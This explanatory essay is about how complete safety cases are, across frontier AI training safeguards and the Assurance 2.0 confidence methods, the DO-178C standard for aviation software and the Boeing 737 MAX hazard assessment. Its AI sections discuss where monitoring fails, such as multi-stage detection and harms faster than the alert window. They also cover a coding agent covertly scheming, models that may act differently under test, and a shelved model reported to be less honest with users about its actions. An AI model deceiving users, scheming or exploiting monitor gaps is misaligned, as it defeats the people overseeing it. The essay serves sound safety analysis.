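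Some of the safeguards also have several stages that must all work. In the August system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which can escalate them to staff. If each of these three stages independently handled 90% of real cases correctly, the monitoring would catch about 73% of them. Three independent layers that each caught 90% would together catch 99.9%, because a case would only need to be caught by one of them. Counting the stages as layers would therefore overstate how much the monitoring catches.

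Monitoring can also be too slow to prevent harm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An action that does its damage in ten minutes could be over before anyone intervenes. For harms this fast, the developer has to rely on alignment, containment and whatever automatic blocking exists.

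### What the September guidelines offer for completeness

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* turned this scheme into guidelines for safety documentation, with sections on technical safeguards, operations and investigating incidents in which a model was misaligned. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes alignment training, containment and monitoring as the guidelines' main pillars, and notes that they cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI says the guidelines "should be part of" a safety case, which is a weaker claim than saying they make up a complete one.

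Several of the guidelines would help a developer find missing threats. OpenAI recommends testing the sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run itself, and testing every service the model could touch. Testing with a model from the same run gives better evidence of what such a model can break than testing with an older one. The model may still miss a weakness that a later version finds, or not use its full ability. The guidelines also include pre-mortems, in which people assume that a project has failed and explain why. These can reveal threats that a review of existing safeguards would miss.

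Other guidelines protect the layers from failing together. The automated graders that reward the model during training should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because otherwise training could teach the model to write reasoning that satisfies the grader and misleads the monitor. Storing records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them keeps a containment failure from also destroying the evidence investigators need. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, mentions that developers should also be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models. Otherwise, one bad model could damage several later models and possibly the systems that monitor them.

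The same report describes a process in which any of several senior managers could veto a training run. The vetoes are a kind of layer, because one objection is enough to stop the run. But the managers all review the same safety documentation, so they may all overlook the same gap. Assigning one of them to look for threats outside the documentation would make their mistakes less alike.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, includes "Residual risk completeness" in his summary of the operational guidelines, and comments that he continues to worry about "the enumeration pattern". The worry is reasonable. A developer can list the risks that remain after applying each safeguard, and reviewers can check that list against the threats in the document, but the list will include only risks that somebody has thought of. Mowshowitz considers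 the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

The guidelines cover the layers in the table better than the threats. They describe how to improve each layer and, in a few places, how to keep one layer's failure from spreading to the others. Red-teaming, pre-mortems and incident investigations can add threats to the table, but they can't show that the list of threats is complete. The containment OpenAI describes also mainly limits what the model can reach. Stopping outsiders from reaching the model is a separate task, because a sandbox that no model can escape might still let someone in to steal the model.

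### Judging whether the layers are enough

By November, OpenAI had four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. It now relies on different layers at different stages. During training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring, and it believes training should take place without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. An argument that the layers are enough at one stage therefore doesn't automatically hold at the next, because the threats and the layers are both different. Coverage can also vary within a stage. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in "most" deployment settings, so the remaining settings lack that layer.

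OpenAI says that at each stage it evaluates "whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This is the right question for a layered defence. To check the answer, an outside reviewer would need to know which threats the evaluation considered, how many attempts got through every layer, and what level of risk the company considers acceptable.

Westover expects such evaluations to go badly. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, and under commercial pressure they would probably let dangerous models through. The difficulty of measuring overlap supports the first part of his argument, especially for a model that might behave differently under test. His prediction about commercial pressure is less certain.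 In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi, the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and had been less honest with users about its actions. So a company will sometimes hold back a model over safety results, though this decision was easier than many that auditors would face, because one layer had clearly become weaker. If two layers had begun to miss the same attempts while their separate scores stayed level, those scores would have given OpenAI no reason to stop.

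## How doubt about completeness is recorded and weighed

A reviewer may suspect that a hazard is missing from a list, or that two layers miss the same attempts, before anyone can prove it. Engineers call a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. Authors can record defeaters alongside the case's claims, and several groups have tried to calculate how much such doubts should lower confidence in the top-level claim.

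### Attaching a doubt to a side-claim

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle a defeater. Suppose the control system with three hazards has good evidence for every subclaim, but a reviewer thinks the team rushed the hazard analysis.

1. The reviewer attaches a defeater, "cases were overlooked", to the side-claim that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards.
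2. The side-claim loses its support, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. The three subclaims keep theirs.
3. Somebody investigates the doubt and records the findings as a small argument beneath the defeater.
4. Depending on the findings, the team refutes the defeater, repairs the case or accepts the doubt as residual.

At step 2 the claims become "unsupported" rather than "false". If there is a fourth hazard, H4, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, but the system may still be safe because H4 may be too rare to matter.

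To refute the defeater, the team has to show that it is false. A vague doubt such as "cases were overlooked" is hard to refute, because doing so amounts to proving the side-claim. A specific doubt, such as "the analysis left out power failures", is easier to refute, for example by showing that the controller shuts down safely when it loses power. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping refuted defeaters in the case as commentary, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

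If the team finds a real omission, it has to repair the case and perhaps the system too, for instance by adding a monitor that detects the new hazard in operation.

The team can also knowingly accept a defeater without resolving it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, say the team should first consider how likely it is to be wrong about the doubt and how bad the worst consequences would be. Small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable, but not a hundred. A general doubt about completeness will rarely pass this test, because nobody knows the worst consequence of a hazard that nobody has identified. It can pass if something limits the harm whatever the cause, as the 200-litre supply does in the tank example.

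Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an argument that a new electric light is OK, supported by three subclaims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring. A reviewer objects that these aren't enough, because each part might work today and fail next month. The electrician can answer this objection for the bulb, which is a long-life LED, but nobody can answer it for the switch or the wiring, so the top-level claim stays unsupported until somebody extends the argument to cover future failures. The argument covered every part but not the period over which the parts had to work, and checking the list of parts would not have revealed that omission.

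The software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe treats each step of an argument as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. A case without defeaters may therefore have been reviewed closely or not at all. GSN diagrams can also show challenges, but experts must judge how much of the argument a successful challenge affects.

### Arguing by elimination

The software engineers Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed building the whole case out of doubts. Their method, eliminative argumentation, borrows Francis Bacon's 1620 idea of establishing a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. For the light, an author would start from the claim "the light is faulty", list the possible reasons (a faulty bulb, switch or wiring) and refute each one.

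Two different statements connect the reasons to the claim:

- If the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty, the light is faulty.
- If the light is faulty, the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty.

The first statement is obviously true, but it doesn't help. An author who has refuted all three reasons can conclude that the light works only by using the second statement, that there are no other reasons. This is logically equivalent to "if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK, the light is OK", which is the step in the ordinary argument. Eliminative argumentation therefore needs the same side-claim, and its list of doubts can be incomplete in the same way as a list of hazards.

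Adding a catch-all doubt, such as "the system might be unsafe for some other reason", has the same drawback as adding "every other hazard" to a list of hazards. Bloomfield and colleagues compare defeaters in an argument to hazards in a system, and the search for defeaters to hazard analysis. If the comparison holds, reviewers with the same training who use the same diagram will also share blind spots about what could be wrong with the argument.

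The case for eliminative argumentation is mainly psychological. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them, and asking them to list ways it could be unsafe directs their attention to evidence they might otherwise miss. Bloomfield and colleagues mention reports of successful use on real systems, but they prefer positive arguments challenged by defeaters.

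### A separate argument about confidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, put doubts about completeness in a second document. They complain that safety arguments grow long and rambling because authors include anything that might bear on safety, often "just in case". Their safety argument contains only claims about the system and how its design deals with each hazard. The second document, a confidence argument, gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. An author would discuss how well the team searched for hazards there.

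Assurance claim points, drawn as small black rectangles on the GSN diagram, connect the safety argument to the confidence argument. In the control system, one would sit on the link to the hazard list, where the author has to show in the confidence argument that the list suits this system and its use and has no flaws. Another would sit between the top-level claim and the subclaims, where the author has to show that dealing with the listed hazards is enough. There would also be one on each link between a claim and its evidence.

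At every point, the confidence argument has to establish three things:

- There are grounds for believing the assertion.
- The author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits.
- Those gaps are too small to cause concern.

The second item is itself a list that would have to be complete. Hawkins and colleagues ask only that authors identify the gaps "as completely as practicable", which is realistic but doesn't solve the original problem. A team that records the lack of a chemist in its workshop knows where to look for missing hazards, but a team that never realized it needed one has the same gap and no record of it.

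Recording known gaps is still useful because they show where evidence against the safety argument might turn up. For example, if nobody has checked a program for endless loops, a reviewer can ask how likely a check would be to find one.

Hawkins and colleagues' scheme improves on an assumption oval that reads "all hazards are completely and correctly identified", because the author has to defend that statement. But the safety argument looks the same whether the defence is strong or weak, so a manager who reads only that argument could miss a serious doubt. In Assurance 2.0, the side-claim is part of the main argument, and a defeater attached to it visibly removes support from the top-level claim.

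### Adding up the doubts

A number can show how much a doubtful side-claim matters. Let confidence in a claim be someone's estimate of the probability that it is true, and let doubt be 1 minus confidence. An upper limit on the doubt in a parent claim then follows in three steps:

1. If the side-claim and all the subclaims are true, the parent is true.
2. So if the parent is false, at least one of them must be false.
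3. The probability that at least one of several statements is false is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false.

Therefore:

- doubt in the parent ≤ doubt in the side-claim + the sum of the doubts in the subclaims

This holds whether or not the claims are independent. Suppose a parent has eight subclaims with 0.5% doubt each, and a side-claim with 5% doubt:

| | Doubt in each subclaim | Doubt in the side-claim | Upper limit for the parent |
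|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5% | 5% | 9% |
| Better evidence for all eight subclaims | 0.1% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Better support for the side-claim | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

A fivefold improvement in the evidence for the side-claim lowers the limit more than a fivefold improvement in all eight bodies of evidence for the subclaims. The limit can't fall below 5% until somebody reduces the doubt about completeness, however good the evidence for the subclaims becomes. Assuming independence lowers the starting figure only from 9% to 8.7%.

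The actual doubt may be well below the limit, because a parent claim can be true even if one of its subclaims is false. The limit soon becomes useless as a case grows. With 200 leaves at 0.5% doubt each, the sum is 100%, which does not constrain the doubt in the top-level claim. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this calculation for general use, but they still suggest it as a supplement that can show where to investigate further.

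### Doubt in an argument and the risk of an accident

A 9% doubt in the claim that a system is acceptably safe doesn't mean that there is a 9% chance of an accident. It means that the argument might be wrong, in which case the risk is whatever it would be without the argument's support. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that connects the two. In words:

- overall risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right) + doubt × (risk if the argument is wrong)

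Suppose the argument concludes that the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 per year, and the doubt is the full 9%. If the chance would be 1 in 100 with the argument wrong, the overall risk is:

- 0.91 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

This risk is ten times the figure in the claim, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the chance of an accident were only 1 in 5,000 when the argument is wrong, the overall risk would be about 1 in 9,000 and the doubt would hardly matter. To judge how much a possible gap in the list matters, a decision-maker therefore needs some idea of how dangerous the system would be with that gap.

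### Calculations that depend on the reason for the list

In Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method, the calculation depends on why the parent claim has several subclaims. The method always multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim.

When two subclaims support the same conclusion in different ways, the method multiplies their doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis of its text gives 90%, the combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. But if the author is only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two are diverse enough, overall confidence is just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% that testing alone seemed to give.

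When subclaims build on one another in sequence, the method multiplies their confidences. In an AI safety case from earlier work by Barrett and others, the parent claim was that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week. This required detecting a new kind of attack within a day (48% confidence), revising the safety case within five days of that (81%) and taking the system offline within another day (56%). The product is about 22%. The older calculation adds the doubts instead, and because they total 115%, it gives no confidence.

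When subclaims cover separate parts of a problem, such as different hazards, the method takes a weighted average of the confidence in each subclaim. Suppose 60% of the concern is about hazard H1 alone, 30% about hazard H2 alone and 10% about everything else, and confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The average is 90.5%, and multiplying it by 99% confidence in the side-claim gives 89.6%.

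This average overstates confidence in a parent claim such as "every hazard is acceptably controlled", which is true only if all the subclaims are. Someone who is 80% sure of one subclaim can't be more than 80% sure of the parent. The 90.5% is better read as the share of the author's concerns that the evidence has removed. In the example with eight subclaims, equal weights give a doubt of 5.5% before the subclaims are improved and 5.1% after, so the side-claim remains the main source of doubt even when the average is used.

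For subclaims with more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others. In their example, the original argument assumes that the test oracle is correct. The network shows that an incorrect program would then pass its tests about 33% of the time. Checking beforehand that the specification is testable lowers this to 13%. They admit they made up the input probabilities, and they value such models more for exploring "what if" questions than for the exact results.

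### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Not everyone thinks numbers help. Bloomfield and Rushby cite one disaster that favors using them and another that counts against it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number might have prevented. But managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, even though engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather.

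In 2016, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. As Bloomfield and Rushby report, they found that every one could produce implausible results. One counterexample concerns completeness directly. A system has two hazards, and the author has 90% confidence in the subclaims that the developer eliminated them. Graydon and Holloway took a method by Zhao and colleagues and varied only the confidence that the hazard list was complete:

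| Confidence in the hazard list | Confidence in safety, original method | Confidence in safety, multiplying by the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

With the original method, an author who is almost certain the list is incomplete still has 86% confidence in safety. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply, shown in the right-hand column, deals with this counterexample by making confidence in safety fall along with confidence in the list. They would also reject the argument in the last row before calculating anything, because nobody could accept such a side-claim as true.

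In another counterexample, a parent claim has twenty subclaims, nineteen with 99% confidence and one with 10%. A simple average gives about 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers must first accept each subclaim as true, and would have rejected the weak one. That works for a subclaim at 10%, but one at 70% might get through the first check, and the average would then be almost 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that reviewers will notice a weak subclaim from the numbers, which is true if they look at the individual figures and not only at the average.

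Graydon and Holloway also showed that an average can depend on how the author divides the claim. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten subclaims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because hazards and components divide naturally and a smaller body of evidence would earn less confidence. A simpler defence is to keep the weights fixed, so that the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replaced and the average stays at 72.5%.

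Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that surveys and interviews have found little enthusiasm for quantitative methods among people who evaluate safety cases. They also offer no data on whether claims given 90% confidence turn out true nine times in ten. Without such data, the confidence figures are better suited to comparing parts of one argument than to deciding whether a system is safe enough.

### Separating disbelief from ignorance

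A confidence of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, keep these apart by using Subjective Logic, which replaces a single probability with three numbers that add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are:

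- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Suppose a hazard analysis method has produced twenty lists, and engineers later found a hazard missing from one of them. Belief that the method's next list is complete is then 86%, disbelief is 5% and uncertainty is 9%. For a new method with no record, uncertainty is 100%. The formulas can't allow for undiscovered gaps in the other nineteen lists.

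Herd and colleagues also require a justification for each step of the argument, made up of two opinions, one on how believable the conclusion is if the premise is true and one on how believable it is if the premise is false. An author can instead carry an assumption up through the argument as a condition, so that the final claim is "the system is safe, given that the hazard list is complete". The author then doesn't have to choose a number for completeness, but whoever decides whether to use the system has to judge whether the condition holds.

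Bloomfield and Rushby had already judged an earlier method based on Subjective Logic a poor fit for Assurance 2.0. They want reviewers to decide whether an argument is sound before anyone calculates its strength, and they think such methods try to do both at once.

### A risk budget for a coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) contains a trial safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants to use an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots that work alongside people. The top-level claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the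 products that contain the agent's code.

The authors divide this probability among branches like a budget, starting with an equal split between harm that involves human malice and harm that doesn't. They split the half without human malice equally between mistakes by the agent and scheming, where the agent covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions. Scheming could cause harm through the product code or through the company's own systems, such as its finances.

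| Branch | Share of the budget | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming, through product code | 1 in 40,000 | Developed furthest |
| Scheming, through company systems | No figure | Outlined |

Scheming has a budget of 1 in 40,000. Barrett and colleagues note that they haven't yet decided how to split it, but the product-code branch already uses all of it. If the company-systems branch were given the same amount, the total for all branches would be 1 in 8,000, which is over the limit of 1 in 10,000. Giving each of them 1 in 80,000 would keep the total within the limit, but the evidence would then have to support a claim twice as strong. The two branches left to other safety cases account for three-quarters of the whole budget.

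A side-claim states that each split sends every harmful scenario to exactly one branch, so that the shares can be added. A scenario with several causes goes to the branch of its main cause. An upper limit would only require every scenario to be in at least one branch, because counting a scenario twice only makes the total too high. The danger is that a scenario is left out of every branch. If a resentful employee and a scheming agent both contribute to an accident, the people writing the malice and scheming cases may each expect the other group to cover it. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater to the side-claim because nobody has tested the rule on such mixed scenarios.

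The trial also shows how a list of doubts can be incomplete. The team recorded 18 defeaters from a brainstorm, from drafting the case and from reviews of the Google DeepMind safety case that the team had built on. When the team compared its case with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, it found risks that the case did not cover, including the agent influencing employees and the agent helping an outsider get into the company's systems. Both risks involve a person and an AI together, and the rule for assigning scenarios is weakest for scenarios like these.

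One of the 18 defeaters challenges the side-claim that the authors have identified all residual risks, because working with the agent may change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues rate this defeater as high in severity and say that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve it. The team therefore can't refute it, and it is too serious to accept as residual. The remaining option is to change the system or the claim, for example by monitoring how employees review code or by covering a shorter period.

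Dividing a budget sets targets but doesn't show that anyone can meet them. For the product-code branch, the case relies on reviews that catch harmful code and on physical limits built into the robots. It also relies on an argument that the agent is unable to scheme, which Barrett and colleagues expect to drop. If the agent attempted sabotage once in the three months, the branch would meet its target with reviewers missing 1 in 100 such attempts and the physical limits failing to contain 1 in 400 of the missed ones. Supporting the 1 in 400 figure by testing alone would take about 1,200 trials without a failure, on the kinds of sabotage that reviewers miss. Barrett and colleagues have not yet set a target for the reviews or gathered the evidence.

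Barrett and colleagues also list as open defeaters that nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 or assessed confidence in it. The formula for overall risk shows why both matter. If unacceptable harm had a 1 in 100 probability when the argument was wrong, the company would need more than 99% confidence in the argument to keep the overall risk below 1 in 10,000. They consider the case too immature for any confidence figure. During the trial, they changed the decision it was meant to support from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence. The list of open defeaters is useful for that decision because it shows what the money should be spent on.

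## Checklists and argued decompositions in aviation and software standards

A reviewer can only attach a doubt about completeness to a side-claim that somebody has written down, and many regulators work without one. They publish a checklist of things to do or show, with no argument that these together suffice, and approve a product once its developer has completed it. Civil aviation has approved software in roughly this way since the 1980s, and it has an excellent safety record.

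### Four questions about a teenage driver

Suppose Tim, the friend whose driving the father wants to judge, passes on all four topics: legal requirements, accident record, reputation and current circumstances. With only this checklist, the father can't tell how much a clean accident record shows if Tim got his licence last week, or whether he should have asked a fifth question, such as how Tim drives at night with a car full of friends.

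To turn the four topics into an argument, the father needs a reason to connect each topic with crashes and a reason to believe that someone who passes all four is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby would take both reasons from the specialists' theory of young men's driving. To test that theory, the specialists might search the records of 10,000 young drivers for those who would have passed all four checks, then count their crashes over the following year. If these drivers rarely crash, the four topics are enough for drivers like them, but if they crash often, and mostly at night with passengers, the list needs another item.

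The theory might produce the same four topics that the father started with. His diagram would still show one claim above four subclaims, but he could now point to the research that supports it, which may have taken years. Bloomfield and Rushby expect widely used theories to become "pre-certified" parts of a safety case, with a template that authors can fill in.

A theory of young drivers doesn't cover Tim's brakes or the road to the game, and Bloomfield and Rushby would give those topics their own theories. If Tim's father lets him go because he passed the four checks, the father has answered a narrower question than the one Tim asked.

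### How civil aviation approves software

The aviation standards body RTCA publishes the main guidelines for aircraft software. The first edition, DO-178, came out in 1982, and DO-178B, a complete rewrite, followed in 1992. Holloway (2015) recounts in *Explicate '78* that compliance with DO-178B was the primary route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011. Its committee had instructions to keep it compatible with DO-178B where possible, so it is an update rather than a new design.

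Before DO-178C applies, a separate safety assessment has to determine the worst effect that a fault in the software could have on the aircraft. This determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet:

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
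| E | None | 0 |

An objective is a statement the developer must show is true, for example that the software's requirements are accurate and consistent. At higher levels, someone independent of the original work must carry out more of the checks. DO-178C suggests activities for meeting the objectives, but a developer can propose others.

The testing objectives show how the demands increase. Suppose a program should deploy an aircraft's thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. At Level C, the tests have to run every statement in the program, which one test with both conditions true can do. At Level B, the tests also have to make the decision come out both true and false, so the developer could add a test with both conditions false. At Level A, the tests have to show that each condition independently affects the outcome, which requires tests where only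 one condition is true.

Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". The program passes the tests for Levels C and B, because "or" and "and" give the same answer when both conditions are true and when both are false. A Level A test with the throttle at idle and the wheels off the ground would deploy the reversers and expose the mistake. But if the program should also have checked a third condition that nobody thought of, tests of the two existing conditions could satisfy the Level A objective without revealing the omission.

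DO-178C and its companion documents give reasons like this for only a few objectives. Rushby points out that this causes trouble for anyone who wants to use a different method. DO-178C allows alternatives if the applicant explains why they will satisfy the objectives, but it doesn't explain why its own methods do.

### Looking for the argument in DO-178C

In *Explicate ’78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write down the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. Their rules were to stay faithful to the text, speculate as little as possible, and finish the argument before judging it.

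For Level D, their top-level claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two subclaims support it:

- The software's high-level requirements properly reflect what the aircraft's systems need from it.
- The finished code properly reflects those high-level requirements.

Both subclaims are about correctness, but the parent claim is about safety. Correct software can still cause harm if its requirements are dangerous. Holloway and Graydon therefore had to add the assumption that a separate safety process has put everything needed for safety into the system requirements. Developers must also send any requirements they add during development to the safety process for examination. If all this happens, correct software is safe. This dependence is so hard to see in the text of DO-178C that some of the standard's critics seem unaware of it.

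At the next level of the argument, three objectives support the subclaim about high-level requirements: these requirements must comply with the system requirements, be traceable to them, and be accurate and consistent. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why these three objectives are enough, so they wrote only that showing that they are met "is sufficient for Level D software". They call this kind of justification trivial, and they had to use it in most of the steps they reconstructed.

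DO-178C lists three objectives for high-level requirements at Level D, six at Level C, and seven at Levels B and A. If the first three are sufficient, the other four seem unnecessary, and if they aren't, the list for Level D seems incomplete. The list probably grows because more dangerous software calls for more confidence. But DO-178C doesn't specify how much confidence each objective adds, so a reader can't check whether three objectives are enough for Level D or seven for Level A. Holloway and Graydon conclude that judging this requires the details of an actual project.

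Rushby examines the same seven objectives but guesses at their purpose. He suggests that they support the claim that the high-level requirements correctly represent the system requirements. This claim needs two subclaims: everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the high-level requirements, and the high-level requirements contain nothing extra. He finds one objective for each subclaim and reads some of the remaining five as reasons for confidence in the first two. For example, if the requirements are verifiable, people can check them more reliably.

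This argument is plausible, but it may not be the committee's. Rushby thinks a sound argument must have informed the committee's deliberations, but Holloway and Graydon give a reason to doubt that there was a single argument. They report that the committee generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but not on why, and agreed even less on the reasons for assigning objectives to levels.

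Under DO-178C, the documents a developer offers as evidence should be complete, among other qualities. But in their reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon found that no objective directly requires the developer to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete, so they could only record this as an assumption. Some of the regulator's assessors may ask for a demonstration anyway, which could help explain why developers report such different amounts of effort to get approval.

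### What the safety record can prove

A checklist can preserve useful knowledge that nobody has managed to turn into an argument. Engineers add items after failures and near misses, and later developers benefit even if they have never heard of the incident. Developers also know in advance what they have to produce, and regulators can ask the same things of everyone. Committee members can agree to require an objective even when they disagree about why it matters.

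Rushby wrote in 2015 that modern aircraft were extraordinarily safe and that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software. Some incidents resulted from faulty requirements for systems that use software, but DO-178C doesn't cover those requirements. So the part of the process that DO-178C covers had worked very well.

It is harder to say how much of the safety record is due to the list. Software approved under DO-178C at Level A has to satisfy all 71 objectives or an accepted alternative, so its record can't show whether all 71 are essential or 20 of them provide nearly all the benefit. Level D doesn't require 45 of the objectives, but a fault in Level D software can do little harm, so a good safety record there doesn't show that the 45 are unnecessary at Level A.

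Aviation's safety record also reflects other safeguards, including redundant equipment, trained crews, maintenance and the separate safety assessment. An industry that copied the list without these safeguards might get worse results. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would not serve an industry where software developers usually write their own requirements.

The record is good evidence that the list has worked for the kinds of software aircraft have carried so far, alongside aviation's other protections. It is weaker evidence that the list will work for new technology. While writing DO-178C, the committee also produced supplements for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods. People had to decide that these techniques needed extra guidance, because nobody can tell from a list without reasons where it stops being enough. In a presentation on safety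 cases, Kelly (2011) similarly complains that the completeness of prescriptive rules is hard to judge when the arguments are implicit.

The same difficulty arises when a developer wants to replace an item on the list. Researchers at the University of York and QinetiQ studied whether methods such as formal proof could replace some of the testing in DO-178B. They had to argue that the new evidence would be at least as convincing as the old. To argue this, a developer needs to know what the tests were meant to establish, and a list that only requires testing doesn't include that information.

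### Three properties in place of many objectives

In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held a workshop that led to a different approach. Instead of listing dozens of objectives, the participants and their successors defined three Overarching Properties. A product that has all three should be suitable for use on an aircraft. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them roughly as follows:

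- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do correctly and completely captures what the people with a stake in it need.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The reason for having these three is fairly clear. Every part of the product is either required by the description or not. For the required parts, the description has to be right and the product has to match it, while the other parts have to be harmless. Unrequired parts can appear when a developer reuses an existing component but needs only some of its functions.

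Holloway says that the three properties are assumed to be sufficient and that nobody has conclusively demonstrated it. Since 2016, the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties but shouldn't be approved, and by 2019 no one had done so. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the first property, Intent, covers everything the stakeholders need, including whatever the regulations and the safety assessment require. If a doubter proposes a product with a dangerous flaw, a defender can usually reply that the description of its intended behavior should have ruled the flaw out, so the product lacks Intent.

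The broad wording makes the list easier to defend as complete but harder to use to show that a product has the properties. The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 developing criteria for judging whether a product has them. Some criteria applied to the product and others to the developer's processes, and European case studies found deficiencies in both kinds. The group then began to explore requiring an explicit argument for each product. *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists five misconceptions about the properties, including the idea that they need to be compatible with checklist-based compliance.

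The FAA doesn't intend the Overarching Properties to replace DO-178C. A company could keep using DO-178C, or propose compliance with it as the process for ensuring that a product has the three properties. Holloway points out that nobody has proved in the abstract that the current approaches are sufficient. They have a long record of working in practice, and he suggests that practical success might be enough for the Overarching Properties too. That is reasonable, but the Overarching Properties don't have such a record yet.

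An applicant using the Overarching Properties must state two assumptions but doesn't have to justify them. The first is that the stakeholders know enough to say what they need, and the second is that the safety assessment lies outside the properties. Like DO-178C, the properties therefore depend on someone else having identified the hazards correctly.

### The hazard assessment for the Boeing 737 MAX

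On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Boeing had carried out the required hazard assessment, which included the possibility that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assessment in a September 2019 report. Boeing had classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification relied on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and follow a known procedure if necessary.

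Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it. But the tests didn't simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A failed sensor can also trigger alerts about airspeed and altitude and make the control column shake, which warns of a stall. The pilots on the accident flights had to deal with several warnings at once, and they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

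Indonesia's accident investigators reached a similar conclusion in their October 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. They found that the assumptions about pilots were incorrect, even though they were consistent with industry guidelines. Because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the warnings, Boeing had considered it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor. Some evidence against the assumptions existed before the crashes. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic.

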